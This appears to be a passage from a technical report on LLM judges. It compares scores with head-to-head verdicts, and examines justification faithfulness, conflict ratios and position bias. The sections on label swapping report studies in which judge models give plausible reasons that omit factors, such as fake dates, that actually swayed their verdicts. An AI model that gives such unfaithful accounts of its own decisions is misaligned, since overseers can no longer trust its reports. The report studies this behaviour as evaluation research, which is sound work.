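A judge's written explanation can show a difference between two responses that get the same score. Suppose a judge gives both egg answers a 4. For answer A it writes, "Accurate, and it includes the two-hour rule, but the last sentence partly repeats the first." For answer B it writes, "Accurate and clear, but it does not say that the eggs must go into the fridge within two hours." Both scores follow the egg rubric, which describes a 4 as correct and usable, with a small gap or some unclear wording. But the repetition in A is a matter of style, while the omission in B could make someone ill.

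How much a reader can rely on those words depends on three properties:

- A justification is consistent if it supports the score, so that someone who read only the rubric and the justification would give roughly the same score.
- It is correct if its claims about the response are true and it leaves out no important flaw.
- It is faithful if the considerations it mentions are the ones that produced the score.

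A justification can have some of these properties without the others. If the judge really marked B down for being short, its remark about the two-hour rule would be consistent with a 4 and correct about B, but unfaithful. If the judge misread B as giving no storage time and took off a point for that, a justification giving that reason would be faithful but incorrect.

### Finding a flaw and deciding what it costs

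A judge can describe a response correctly and still give it an inaccurate score. *RealMath-Eval* tests judges on 224 answers that high-school students wrote in mathematics exams. The judges had to say which of the student's steps were right and which were wrong before giving a score. Gemini 3 Pro's score differed from the expert's by two points or more on 64 of the answers.

In one case, the student wrote 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. Gemini labeled this a major error but scored the answer 11 out of 14 because the student had carried out the later steps sensibly on the wrong function. The expert gave it 2. In another case, the student did not prove a claim about a sequence for every term and also made a mistake in a sum. Gemini identified both errors, deducted one point for the missing proof and three for the sum, and scored the answer 10. The expert gave it 5.

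Both justifications were consistent with their scores and correct about the main error, but the judge penalised the error less than the expert did. These are two of only four published cases, all from one judge, so they don't show how often this happens. The researchers also sorted the 64 large disagreements by type. In 26 of them, the judge and the expert differed over how severely to penalise a mistake, but the counts don't show how often the judge had noticed the mistake. The rubric was clear enough for people to apply, since on 50 answers a second human marker gave the same score as the first 82% of the time and was never two points away.

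Human experts do not always agree on how many points to deduct for a flaw either. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes a Thai bar-exam essay that reached the right conclusion without citing the provision that decided the case. One examiner pointed out the omission and gave the essay 1 point. A second thought the provision was implicit in the reasoning and gave 7, and a third gave 8. Claude 4.6 Opus pointed out the same omission as the first examiner and gave 5.5.

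A score of 4 depends on which flaws the judge found and how much it took off for each. The justification usually lists the flaws but not the deductions, so a reader who thinks food safety matters more than style can use the two justifications to rank A above B, even though the judge gave them the same score.

### Convincing reasons for wrong verdicts

Using the justifications this way assumes that they are correct, but a justification that fits its score well may still be wrong. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) showed this with head-to-head judgements in *PRIMEAPE*. They collected 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. For each pair, a person chose the better response or declared a tie on five criteria, such as truthfulness and overall quality, and explained each choice. Twelve judge models then did the same, writing their reasons before each verdict.

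Mikhailov and colleagues examined the judge's verdicts that differed from the human one. A program that tests whether one text implies another inferred the judge's verdict from 65.8% of the justifications for these verdicts. People also read a sample of justifications in three languages, without seeing the question or the responses. When the judge's verdict was wrong, they could identify it from 87% of the justifications. Only 2% suggested the correct verdict, and the readers could not tell in most of the remaining 11%.

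Some justifications state which response is better, which makes the verdict easy to recover. But when the researchers masked these statements, the program still inferred the judge's wrong verdict from 59.0% of the justifications and the human verdict from 22.5%. Justifications for wrong verdicts did cover less of what the human annotator had written than justifications for correct verdicts. A reader can only notice this by comparing them with human reasons, and in that case a human verdict is available too.

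"Wrong" here means that the judge disagreed with one annotator, whose work another person reviewed. In 8.9% of comparisons, the five strongest judges all gave the same verdict and the annotator rejected it. In 57% of those cases, the judges preferred one response and the annotator called a tie. A judge can therefore argue persuasively that one of two close responses is better when a careful person sees no difference.

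*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) had models choose between responses and compared their critiques with human ones. It also found that the models often chose the right response but gave a flawed critique. When models solved mathematics problems, a correct answer nearly always came with valid working. One reason for the difference may be that a choice between responses has only two or three possible outcomes, so a judge can easily be right by luck. The test also counts a critique as flawed if it differs from the human one, although two people can prefer the same response for different good reasons.

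*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether judge models object to faulty answers for the right reason. The faulty answers relied on a clause that a newer version of the document had replaced. Qwen2.5 14B objected to 62% of these answers and Gemma to 76%, but they objected because the clause was no longer in force in only 33% and 24% of cases. The judges nearly always pointed to the right clause, so most of the drop came from wrong reasons. The exact figures are uncertain, because the program that checked the reasons agreed with a human annotator on only 35 of 50 replies.

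Developers can train judges to give better reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team and two Chinese universities, measures how well a judge's reasons match human reasons. The paper calls this "rationale consistency", but the measure is closer to what this report calls correctness. Training a judge only to reach the right verdict made its reasons match less well. Rewarding both the verdict and the reasons reversed that decline and raised accuracy on two benchmarks by an average of 5% over judges trained on verdicts alone.

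### Whether the reasons or the score come first

Faithfulness is harder to check than correctness because it concerns how the judge arrived at the score. Written reasons can influence the score only if the judge writes them first, though reasons written afterwards may still describe what influenced the score.

Many recent models reason in a hidden passage before they reply. When such a judge puts its score at the start of the reply, the score can still depend on that reasoning, which may differ from the justification printed after it.

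What a judge has already written can strongly affect what it writes next. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) examined judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict and concluded that the verdict only copies a decision already present in the reasoning. Earlier scores can have a similar effect. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 score four qualities of each news summary in one reply. Its scores for coherence and for factual consistency, the next quality it scored, had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human raters.

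Whether a judge writes its reasons before or after the score can also change how strict it is. *LLM as a Scorer* (Chen, Chu and Nakayama, 2024) used 25 sets of machine-written dialogues, all with known problems such as repetition or contradictions. An early version of GPT-4 scored them from 1 for no issues to 10 for severe problems. Its average score was 5.34 when it wrote its reasons first and 3.26 when it gave the score first, so it was harsher when the reasons came first.

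The effect did not carry over to the next version of GPT-4, which averaged 7.54 with reasons first and 7.69 with the score first. It also depended on special rules in the prompt, such as giving the number of problems priority over their impact. Without those rules, most scores were lower and the order mattered less. The researchers had no human scores, so their results can't show which order was more accurate.

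Newer studies have found only small or mixed benefits from written reasons. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) found in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* that reasoning before the verdict adds little when the criteria are clear. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that removing explanations did more harm to weaker judges on hard comparisons. In tests by Mikhailov and colleagues, asking for reasons raised agreement with people by 1.4 points when the judge assessed all five criteria in one reply, but lowered it by 1.5 points when the judge assessed each criterion separately. The 1.4-point gain came entirely from three weak judges that often gave unreadable verdicts, while the other nine lost about half a point on average.

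Hidden reasoning may matter just as little on easy tasks. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten reasoning models check answers against known correct ones, at low and medium reasoning effort. The lower setting changed neither their accuracy nor their leniency. But the judges averaged 96.5% accuracy, so extra reasoning had little room to help. Comparing an answer with a key is also much easier than deciding whether a response deserves a 4 or a 5.

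### Critique first, critique last or no critique

Zhang and colleagues most directly compared writing a critique before the verdict with writing it after. They had two judges, Qwen2.5 3B and GPT-OSS 20B, decide whether responses to medical and scientific questions met each criterion in a rubric. The judges gave a "true" or "false" verdict after a critique, before a critique, or without one. In another condition, they scored each criterion from 0 to 10. The researchers used the results as rewards to train two small models, then had a stronger model, GPT-OSS 120B, grade the trained models on four test sets.

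GPT-OSS 120B also read the response, the criterion, the critique and the verdict, and decided whether the critique supported the verdict. In seven of eight combinations of judge, trained model and subject, critiques written after the verdict supported it more often than critiques written before it.

The table shows averages across the trained models and subjects. Tied pairs are pairs of responses to the same question that received the same reward. Test scores are out of 100. A dash marks a result that the paper gives only as a chart.

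| Judge's output | Tied pairs, Qwen2.5 3B | Tied pairs, GPT-OSS 20B | Test score, Qwen2.5 3B | Test score, GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique, then true or false | 33.3% | 31.8% | 34.1 | 35.2 |
| True or false only | 39.8% | 41.3% | 34.9 | 35.0 |
| True or false, then critique | 39.2% | 31.1% | 35.9 | 35.3 |
| 0 to 10, then critique | – | – | 34.4 | 36.3 |

With the smaller judge, writing the critique first produced the fewest ties but the worst trained models. The extra distinctions apparently did not help, perhaps because many of them were wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's inaccurate critique can lead it to a wrong verdict. With the larger judge, writing the critique before or after the score made almost no difference to the trained models. The tie rates come from a single training run per condition, and the high average of 41.3% is due to one unusual run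 in which 69.4% of pairs tied. The other three runs in that group average 31.9%.

The table also shows that, with the smaller judge, adding a critique after the verdict raised the test score by one point over the verdict alone, even though the critique came too late to affect the verdict. Perhaps asking for a critique in the prompt changes the verdict. The difference may also be due to chance, since the standard deviation between repeated runs of the same condition ranged from 0.2 to 2.1 points.

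The judges also accepted more criteria as met when they gave the verdict before the critique than when they wrote the critique first. They correctly accepted more of the criteria that a response met, but also wrongly accepted more that it didn't meet. Of the three formats, giving the verdict first and a critique after it was the most accurate in five of the eight combinations. Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy against the majority vote of three stronger models rather than human judgments.

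Compared with true-or-false verdicts, 0-to-10 scores reduced ties in all eight combinations and led to better models after training in 10 of 16 comparisons. But the two prompts printed in the paper also differ in order, with the 0-to-10 score coming before the critique and the true-or-false verdict coming after it.

Comparing the 0-to-10 scores with the true-or-false verdicts that also came before the critique removes this difference. The 0-to-10 scale then did better in seven of the eight comparisons that used the larger judge and in none of the eight that used the smaller one. A finer scale therefore seems to help training only if the judge is good enough to use it.

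The critiques were less consistent with 0-to-10 scores than with true-or-false verdicts in seven of the eight combinations. Giving the score before the critique cannot explain this, because that order should have made them more consistent. A more likely explanation is that a critique can easily show whether a response meets a criterion but can rarely show that it deserves a 6 rather than a 7. On the egg rubric's 1-to-5 scale, "leaves out one useful caveat" could support a 3, a 4 or a 5.

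### Why a better fit is not evidence of faithfulness

A judge model that gives its score first can write a justification to fit that score, so the higher consistency of critiques written after the score does not necessarily make them more trustworthy.

Suppose one judge picks a 4 or a 5 for egg answer B at random, prints the score and then writes an explanation to fit it. If it writes well, 98% of its justifications might support their scores. A second judge first lists B's strengths and weaknesses and works out the score from the list, but it sometimes makes a mistake in the last step, so only 90% of its justifications support their scores. The first judge is more consistent, even though its reasons never affect the score and the second judge's reasons nearly always do.

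*Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (2025) describes something close to the first case. A model trained to score essays and explain the scores wrote clearer and better organised explanations when the score came first. The paper attributes this to the score giving the explanation a fixed decision to support. The training examples came from a larger model, which was given the scores as a guide because it scored essays poorly when it had to produce both scores and explanations. Its explanations may be correct about the essays, but they cannot describe how it chose the scores, because it was given them.

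A justification that contradicts its score is a useful warning that at least one of them is wrong. For example, the justification might call response B complete and flawless when the score is 3. Even if the two agree, the stated reasons may not have produced the score.

Putting the reasons before the score does not guarantee that they determine it either. A judge model may already be likely to give a certain score when it starts writing, and may produce reasons that fit that score. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* wrote their reasons first, and most of their wrong verdicts still came with reasons that supported them. A better test of faithfulness is to change something and see whether the score and the reasons change with it.

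### Changing a label but not the text

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) changed only the labels on the texts that a judge compared. In most of their experiments, one language model wrote two paraphrases of the same summary, so neither was meant to be better. Five small open judges compared them without labels, with labels that attributed one to a language model and the other to older software, with those labels swapped, or with a meaningless badge.

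In one test, the judges first saw the swapped labels and then learned the original ones. When they gave a verdict with a brief explanation, they changed the verdict in 76 to 85% of cases, although the summaries were the same. Even when swapped labels left the verdict unchanged, about 43% of Mistral 7B's explanations used language that matched the labels, as did 25 to 35% of Llama 3.1 8B's. The other three judges did this in at most about 10% of cases. For Mistral and Llama, even the meaningless badge had a similar effect.

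If a judge gives the same verdict for different reasons depending on the label, those reasons probably did not decide the verdict. But the measurements are rough. Tapwal and colleagues also report that, when the verdict stayed the same, the explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. By their formula, the paired explanations would be close to opposite in meaning, which seems unlikely when both explain the same verdict. The figure may instead be another measure the paper defines, the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount. The paper gives no confidence intervals.

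Tapwal and colleagues also tested a procedure in which the judge writes notes with quotations, scores each summary from the notes alone, and then gives a verdict. This reduced changes of verdict to 5 to 22%. The judges declared a tie for 82 to 94% of the equivalent summaries, but almost never did so when giving a direct verdict. A tie is the right answer for two equivalent texts, but a judge this ready to declare ties could also miss a small real difference such as the two-hour rule.

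Larger judges also leave factors that affect their verdicts out of their written reasons. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached false labels to pairs of texts and had six judges choose the better text and then give a reason. One label dated a text to 1950 and the other to 2025. Swapping the labels changed how often GPT-4o chose the first of two factual answers by 30 percentage points, but the dates never appeared in its reasons. When Claude 3 Haiku judged creative writing, the change was 71 points, and the dates never appeared in its reasons either.

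Preferring the newer answer to a factual question can be sensible, because the older one may be out of date. That does not justify the preference in creative writing, and it does not explain why the reasons leave out the dates in either case. Judges that often mentioned the dates were still influenced by them. Gemma 3 27B mentioned them in 46% of its reasons for factual answers and Qwen3 235B in 57%, but swapping the date labels shifted their choices by 37 and 32 points.

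Both studies show that a judge can write a plausible justification that leaves out a factor that influenced its verdict. The verdicts were head-to-head, so the studies do not measure how often the justification for a single score from 1 to 5 is unfaithful.

Examining the internal activity of judge models has not settled the question. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) studied 64 open judges and found that a small classifier could often recover the human preference from a judge's internal activity even when the printed verdict was wrong. The study leaves open whether the judge used that information. Finding a signal for "omits the two-hour rule" inside a judge would therefore not prove that the omission lowered B's score.

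### The same score with different justifications

When two responses get the same score but different justifications, the difference in wording may not reflect a difference between the responses. The judge writes each justification without seeing the other response, and might mention a different flaw on another run. Suppose two answers both omit the two-hour rule, and the judge mentions the omission in 40% of its justifications. With one justification for each answer, the chance that exactly one mentions the omission is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48%. A reader relying on those justifications would then think only one answer had the flaw.

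To avoid this mistake, the reader can check both responses for every flaw mentioned in either justification. Here, only A says that the eggs must go into the fridge within two hours, and only A repeats itself, slightly. Both differences exist whether or not they affected the scores. Correct justifications are therefore enough for choosing between the two responses, once the reader decides which flaw matters more.

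Faithfulness matters to someone who wants to know why B got a 4, such as a developer trying to raise its score. The developer can add the missing rule to B, have the judge score it again, and compare the new score with that of a version of B that has a neutral sentence of similar length in the same place.

A single score for each version may not show whether the omission affected B's score. If adding the rule raised B's expected score but left 4 as the most likely score, greedy decoding would print a 4 before and after the change. To detect the difference, the developer would need the score probabilities or repeated runs of each version.

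## Scores compared with head-to-head judgements

If a judge gives egg answers A and B a 4 each, it may be unable to tell them apart, or it may prefer A by less than a full point. A simple way to find out is to show the judge both answers and ask which is better. If it reliably prefers A, and people do too, the scoring method hid a difference that the judge can detect.

### An audit of 7,000 pairs

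Landesberg ran this test on GPT-5 in the audit mentioned earlier, using 7,000 pairs and scores from 0 to 100. The prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and the responses came from Llama models with 70 or 405 billion parameters. The reference labels were quality ratings between 0 and 1 that came with the data.

| | Separate scores | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
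| Tied pairs | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Right when not tied | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Right, counting each tie as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Share of the possible gain over random choice | 21.1% | 61.2% |

In the last row, 0% would be no better than choosing at random, and 100% would mean always choosing the better response.

GPT-5 gave both responses the same score in 3,662 pairs where the reference labels differed. In head-to-head comparisons, it picked a winner in 97.9% of these pairs, and its accuracy was 78.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing. GPT-5 could therefore usually distinguish the responses even when it scored them equally.

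The advantage is smaller for close responses. Across the audit, GPT-5's accuracy in direct comparison rose from 66.3% for pairs with a small gap between the reference labels to 94.1% for pairs with a large one. Its verdict on a close pair would be wrong about a third of the time, compared with half the time for a coin toss.

The audit included 500 easy control pairs, in which one response was deliberately bad. Landesberg warns that they raise the overall results. If both methods judged all 500 correctly, the figures that count ties as half would drop to about 57% for scores and 79% for direct comparison on the other 6,500 pairs. The controls therefore do not create the difference between the two methods.

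The wording of the prompts probably explains part of the drop in ties. The comparison prompt told GPT-5 that it must choose unless the responses were truly indistinguishable, while the scoring prompt did nothing to discourage equal scores. The criteria also differed slightly, with accuracy mentioned only in the scoring prompt and relevance only in the comparison prompt. Neither prompt asked for an explanation, so written reasoning cannot be the cause.

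A judge model pressed to pick a winner will also pick one when it should declare a tie. About 4,190 pairs had tied scores. The reference labels differed for 3,662 of these pairs and were equal for the other 520 or so. GPT-5 declared only about 270 ties in the whole audit, about 80 of them among the pairs with different labels. That leaves at most about 190 ties among the 520 pairs with equal labels, so GPT-5 must have picked a winner in at least 60% of those pairs, where a tie was arguably the right answer.

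The judge's confidence also doesn't reliably separate good verdicts from guesses. In another test, on 490 pairs, Landesberg read the probabilities the judge assigned to the tokens "A" and "B". When the judge strongly favoured A, with an average probability of 0.98, A was the better response only 61% of the time. Asking the judge to state a probability worked better. Its answers between 0.8 and 1 averaged 0.88, and A was better in 76% of those cases.

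### Choosing among four responses

A judge that does well on pairs may not do well at best-of-n selection. In a stricter test, Landesberg gave two judges four responses to each prompt and had them either score each one or compare all six possible pairs. A shorter version used only four of the six comparisons. The table shows the share of the possible gain over random choice that each method achieved.

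| Judge | Prompts | Four scores | Six comparisons | Four comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

Scoring did better with both judges, and the six comparisons used more than twice as many tokens. One possible reason scoring did better is that a set of comparisons may not produce a winner. Suppose a judge prefers response 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, and prefers all three to response 4. Responses 1, 2 and 3 then have two wins each, and the system has to choose among them at random, even though the judge never declared a tie.

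The test is too small to establish that scoring is better. Leaving out two comparisons improved the choice for both judges, which should not happen and suggests that chance had a large effect. Choosing by GPT-5's scores also achieved 79.8% of the possible gain on these 40 prompts but only 21.0% on the 5,000 prompts in Landesberg's main benchmark, so the 40 prompts were not typical.

In a larger analysis of 3,741 prompts, by contrast, ranking the four responses by their wins in direct comparisons achieved more of the possible gain than scores did (51.3% against 20.7%). But hardly any of those prompts had all six possible comparisons, and Landesberg treats the result as exploratory. The safest conclusion is that a developer who wants to select from four responses should test the judge on sets of four.

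### Counting conflicts

*TrustJudge* introduced the conflict ratio, which is the share of response pairs for which the scores and the head-to-head comparison give different results. The three possible results are a win for either response or a tie.

| | Judge prefers A | Judge declares a tie | Judge prefers B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scores higher | Agreement | Conflict | Conflict |
| Equal scores | Conflict | Agreement | Conflict |
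| B scores higher | Conflict | Conflict | Agreement |

If both egg answers get a 4 and the judge then prefers A, the pair counts as a conflict. But the two results are compatible, because a 4 covers a range of quality and A may be nearer the top of that range. The ratio counts this case the same as a real contradiction, where B scores higher but the judge prefers A.

Ties can account for most of the conflict ratio. The two tie rates in Landesberg's audit imply a conflict ratio of at least 55.9%, even if GPT-5 never chose the lower-scored response.

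*TrustJudge* measured the conflict ratio on 10,800 pairs of responses to questions from MT-Bench and ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. To remove ties, it replaced the printed score with an expected score on a scale with up to 100 levels. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the ratio fell from 23.32% to 14.89%.

Most of that reduction came from using probabilities at all. The weighting method from *G-EVAL*, which the researchers ran as a baseline, already lowered the ratio to 15.77%. In another test, with three smaller judges and eight kinds of task, *TrustJudge* reports that its method reduced the average ratio from 23.3% to 20.6%. This was no better than the *G-EVAL* method, which averaged 20.1% in the same table.

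A lower conflict ratio is also weak evidence that the decimals are informative, because random decimals would lower it too. Suppose scores tie in 20 of 100 pairs, the judge picks a winner in all 100 comparisons, and the two methods agree on the other 80 pairs. Breaking the 20 ties by coin toss would make about half of them match the comparison, reducing the conflict ratio from 20% to about 10%. If all of Llama's original conflicts were ties like these, coin tosses would have cut its ratio from 23.32% to about 11.66%, more than the new method did.

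Accuracy is a better test, and the new scores for Llama 70B were only slightly more accurate than ordinary scores. They were closer to the human-checked reference score in 51.8% of cases on the five-point scale and 54.5% on the 100-point scale. The RewardBench results described earlier are stronger evidence that the decimals carry information.

**The printed formula.** The main formula in *TrustJudge* does not compute an ordinary expected score. If P(s) is the judge's probability for score s, the formula gives each score the weight

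exp(P(s)) / (exp(P(1)) + exp(P(2)) + … ),

where the sum runs over all the levels. A score with a probability of 0 still gets a weight, because exp(0) is 1. On a five-level scale, a judge that is certain of a 5 would produce a result of only 3.51, and one that is certain of a 1 would produce 2.49. The distributions used earlier for the egg answers have expected scores of 4.20 and 3.75, but the formula turns these into 3.24 and 3.16 and shrinks the gap from 0.45 to less than 0.09.

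The formula can reverse the order of two responses' expected scores. A response certain to score 4 has an expected score of 4.00, while a response with a 45% chance of a 3 and a 55% chance of a 5 has an expected score of 4.10. The formula gives the first 3.26 and the second 3.23.

This may be a misprint. The accompanying text describes turning the probabilities into logits before normalising them. If those logits are the logarithms of the probabilities, the exponential undoes the logarithm and the result is the usual expected score, which the paper's theoretical appendix also uses. That version is the better one to use when applying the method.

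The conflict ratio also depends heavily on the data. The main dataset was balanced so that every score was equally common, which makes ties rarer than in ordinary use. When Llama 70B judged factuality, coherence and helpfulness separately on responses to 120 ArenaHard questions, the average conflict ratio was 52.2% with ordinary scores and 41.5% with the new ones.

### Easy and hard sets of answers

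*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* tested whether the two methods diverge more when responses are close. Its test suite, SAGE, has 650 questions drawn from RewardBench 2 and from real conversations with chatbots. Each question has two sets of six answers. The easy set comes from six models of very different strength, from Gemini 2.5 Pro down to a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The hard set comes entirely from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so its answers differ much less in quality.

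Thirteen judges compared all 15 pairs in each set, in both orders, and could declare a tie. They also scored each answer twice, and the researchers averaged the two scores. A pair counts as consistent if the judge prefers the answer with the higher average in the comparison. The table shows the results for six judges. The last column gives the share of hard pairs for which swapping the order changed the outcome, including changes between a win and a tie.

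| Judge | Consistent, easy set | Consistent, hard set | Hard set, no explanations | Outcome changed with order, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 77.7% | 41.5% | 41.7% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 69.5% | 33.2% | 35.6% | 33.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.5% | 32.5% | 40.4% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 67.3% | 40.5% | 41.8% | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5% | 40.3% | 31.5% | 57.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 53.1% | 20.2% | 29.8% | 46.7% |

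Consistency fell sharply for every judge when the answers were close. GPT-5-Chat was the most consistent judge on both sets, but its scores and comparisons agreed on only 41.5% of the hard pairs.

The other 58.5% may include tied scores as well as contradictions between the two methods. If two answers have the same average score and the judge then picks a winner, the pair is inconsistent under the stated definition because the winner doesn't have the higher score. If GPT-5-Chat's scores tied on half of the hard pairs, for example, 41.5% consistency would mean that the two methods agreed on 83% of the other half.

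Ties probably explain much of the shortfall. If both methods always picked a winner, even unrelated verdicts would agree about half the time, but agreement was below 42% for all 13 judges on the hard set. Without ties, or verdicts that changed with the order of the answers, the judges would usually have had to prefer the answer they scored lower, which seems unlikely.

The low figures also reflect instability in the comparisons, since scores cannot agree reliably with a verdict that changes when the answers are swapped. Instability cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most stable comparisons of all the judges and still reached only 32.5% consistency.

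When judges gave no explanations, consistency fell for nine of the 13 on the easy set but rose for nine of the 13 on the hard set. GPT-5-Chat's consistency fell from 77.7% to 73.6% on the easy set and hardly changed on the hard set. Explaining their reasoning may help judges apply the same standard to clearly different answers, but it does not seem to make their scores agree better with their head-to-head judgements when the answers are close.

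Twenty graduate students compared answers to 50 of the questions. The outcome changed with the order of the answers for 14.5% of pairs in the easy set and 33.2% in the hard set, so people also found the hard set difficult. Because different students judged the two orders, these figures include disagreement between people, whereas each model was compared only with itself. A single careful person might have changed their verdict on fewer than 33.2% of the hard pairs. The students did not score the answers, so there is no human figure for the consistency between scores and comparisons.

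### Ratings and rankings by people

In an earlier study, *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), people and GPT-3.5 Turbo judged responses from Alpaca 7B, an early open chatbot. They rated individual responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, chose between pairs of the same responses. The ratings disagreed with the choices for 58% of 500 pairs judged by people and 59.4% of about 42,000 pairs judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo.

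As with the conflict ratio, a pair with equal ratings but a clear preference counted as a disagreement. Each method had three possible results, so two unrelated sets of judgements would disagree two-thirds of the time if the results were equally common. The 58% disagreement rate is not far from that. Ties were probably frequent, since around 80% of the responses were rated above 4 and most of GPT-3.5's ratings were 5 or 6. Annotators also judged the pairs with inconsistent results to be closer in quality than the others.

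Ties and random errors do not explain all of Bansal and colleagues' results. They trained one model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of several responses from a chatbot. When people compared the selected responses with those of a reference model, the model trained on choices raised the chatbot's win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and the model trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, the gains were 4 and 5 points respectively.

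The advantage of training on choices disappeared when the evaluation used ratings. If ratings were only a noisier version of the same judgement, they should have shown a smaller advantage for the same model. The difference between 4 and 5 points is too small to establish a reversal, but the pattern suggests that people reward partly different qualities when they rate responses than when they compare them.

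### Why the two methods disagree

The studies offer three explanations. The scores may lose detail, the judge may change its criteria from one pair to the next, or it may detect different features when given both responses.

*TrustJudge* favours the explanation that the scores lose detail, because the judge prefers A to B but the scale is too coarse to record the difference. This fits the many ties and GPT-5's 78.5% accuracy on pairs to which it had given equal scores. If the explanation is correct, scoring each response several times should recover the missing detail.

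Landesberg tested averaging five scores per response on 500 prompts with four responses each. Averaging cut the share of prompts where at least two responses tied for the top score from 99% to 29%, but the share where the judge chose correctly rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Averages of five scores are still quite noisy, but most of the advantage of direct comparison seems to come from something that averaging repeated scores does not provide.

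The number of levels alone would not explain such a large loss on a 100-point scale, where GPT-5 used about 20 different scores. Landesberg calculated that, with the judge's underlying noise held fixed, selection achieved 57.6% of the possible gain with unlimited detail, 54.9% with 20 levels and 40.8% with five. Having too few levels is therefore a more plausible explanation for the loss on a scale from 1 to 5 than on one from 0 to 100, unless the judge gives most of its scores at just a few levels.

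Landesberg also rounded GPT-5's scores to 20 levels, saw no change in the results, and concluded that the coarseness of the scores was only part of the explanation. This check is weak evidence because the scores already had only about 20 values, so rounding barely changed them.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* attributes this to changing criteria, which it calls "situational preference". A judge might favour completeness when it compares egg answer A with B, and brevity when it compares A with a much longer answer. No single score for A could match both verdicts. To test this explanation, the researchers had a judge write one rubric for each question and use it for every pair. The share of outcomes that changed with the order of the answers fell by 16.1%.

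This only partly supports the explanation, since about five-sixths of the inconsistency remained. A rubric may also make a judge more consistent in other ways, for example by prompting a check it would sometimes omit. The researchers did not report whether the fixed rubric made scores and comparisons agree more closely.

If criteria changed often between pairs, the verdicts should contradict one another across pairs, as in a cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. SAGE measures this by counting how many of the 30 verdicts on a question would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. GPT-5-Chat's verdicts required 6.7 changes per question on the hard set. But every pair whose outcome depends on the order of the responses requires at least one change, and there were 6.5 such pairs per question, so cycles added only about 0.2 changes. Some cycles may be hidden, because a pair with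 two conflicting verdicts can fit into a ranking with either response ahead. The graduate students' verdicts required 6.5 changes, but only 5.0 of these came from pairs whose outcome depended on the order, so contradictions across pairs were more visible in their verdicts than in GPT-5-Chat's.

The last explanation is that a second response helps the judge notice qualities it would otherwise overlook. Bansal and colleagues found that people gave higher ratings to responses with more information but preferred the more accurate response when they compared two. One possible reason is that an error is easier to spot when the other response says something different. Similarly, reading egg answer A can alert the judge to the rule missing from B.

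Showing the judge model both responses can help it detect an important omission, but can also cause it to overweight a small difference in length or style, so this does not always improve the judgement.

A few checks can help show which explanation applies to a particular pair. Suppose the judge gives both egg answers a 4 but prefers A in both orders. If A also has a clearly higher expected score, the printed scores lost detail. If the expected scores are equal, the next step is to score B again with a reference answer that includes the two-hour rule. A lower score would suggest that the judge missed the omission when it saw B alone. If the score stays the same, the judge may be giving safety more weight in the comparison than in the score. Scoring B with a rubric that states how many points to deduct for the omission would test this.

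## What can decide a head-to-head judgement besides quality

When two responses are about equally good, a judge that has to pick a winner may choose based on their order, their length or how confident they sound. Head-to-head judgements often detect real differences that separate scores miss, but some of these factors also affect them more than they affect separate scores.

### Position bias

Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer the first response, or the second, regardless of quality. The standard check is to run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the responses the second time. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a study of systems that look up documents before answering, counts a win only if the same answer wins in both orders.

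A simple model shows how a reversal turns two confident verdicts into a tie. The log-odds for egg answer A are ln(P(A)/P(B)), where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that the judge picks A and B. Let d be the judge's preference for A and p its preference for whichever answer comes first. The log-odds for A are d + p when A comes first and d − p when B comes first. The table uses d = 0.5 and p = 3.

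| Order | Log-odds for A | Probability of picking A | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 3.5 | 0.97 | A |
| B first | −2.5 | 0.08 | B |

The judge gives A a probability of 97% when the responses are shown in one order and B a probability of 92% in the other. Because the two verdicts disagree, the standard rule records a tie. This happens whenever the effect of position is stronger than the preference for A. Averaging A's log-odds across the two orders cancels the effect of position and leaves 0.5, which corresponds to a 62% probability for A, so the tie hides the judge's slight preference for A. The cancellation is exact only if the effect of position is equally strong in both orders.

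Picking the same winner in both presentation orders is weak evidence that a judge's verdict is right, because a judge that tossed a coin each time would do so for half of all pairs.

Position bias varies greatly between judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), an audit of 21 judges, measured how far one position's share of wins on MT-Bench departed from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen3 8B. Reasoning models tended to be less biased, but GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 were still off by at least 5 points. On one set of long texts in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o mini chose the same position in 78.7% of pairs even after the two texts were swapped.

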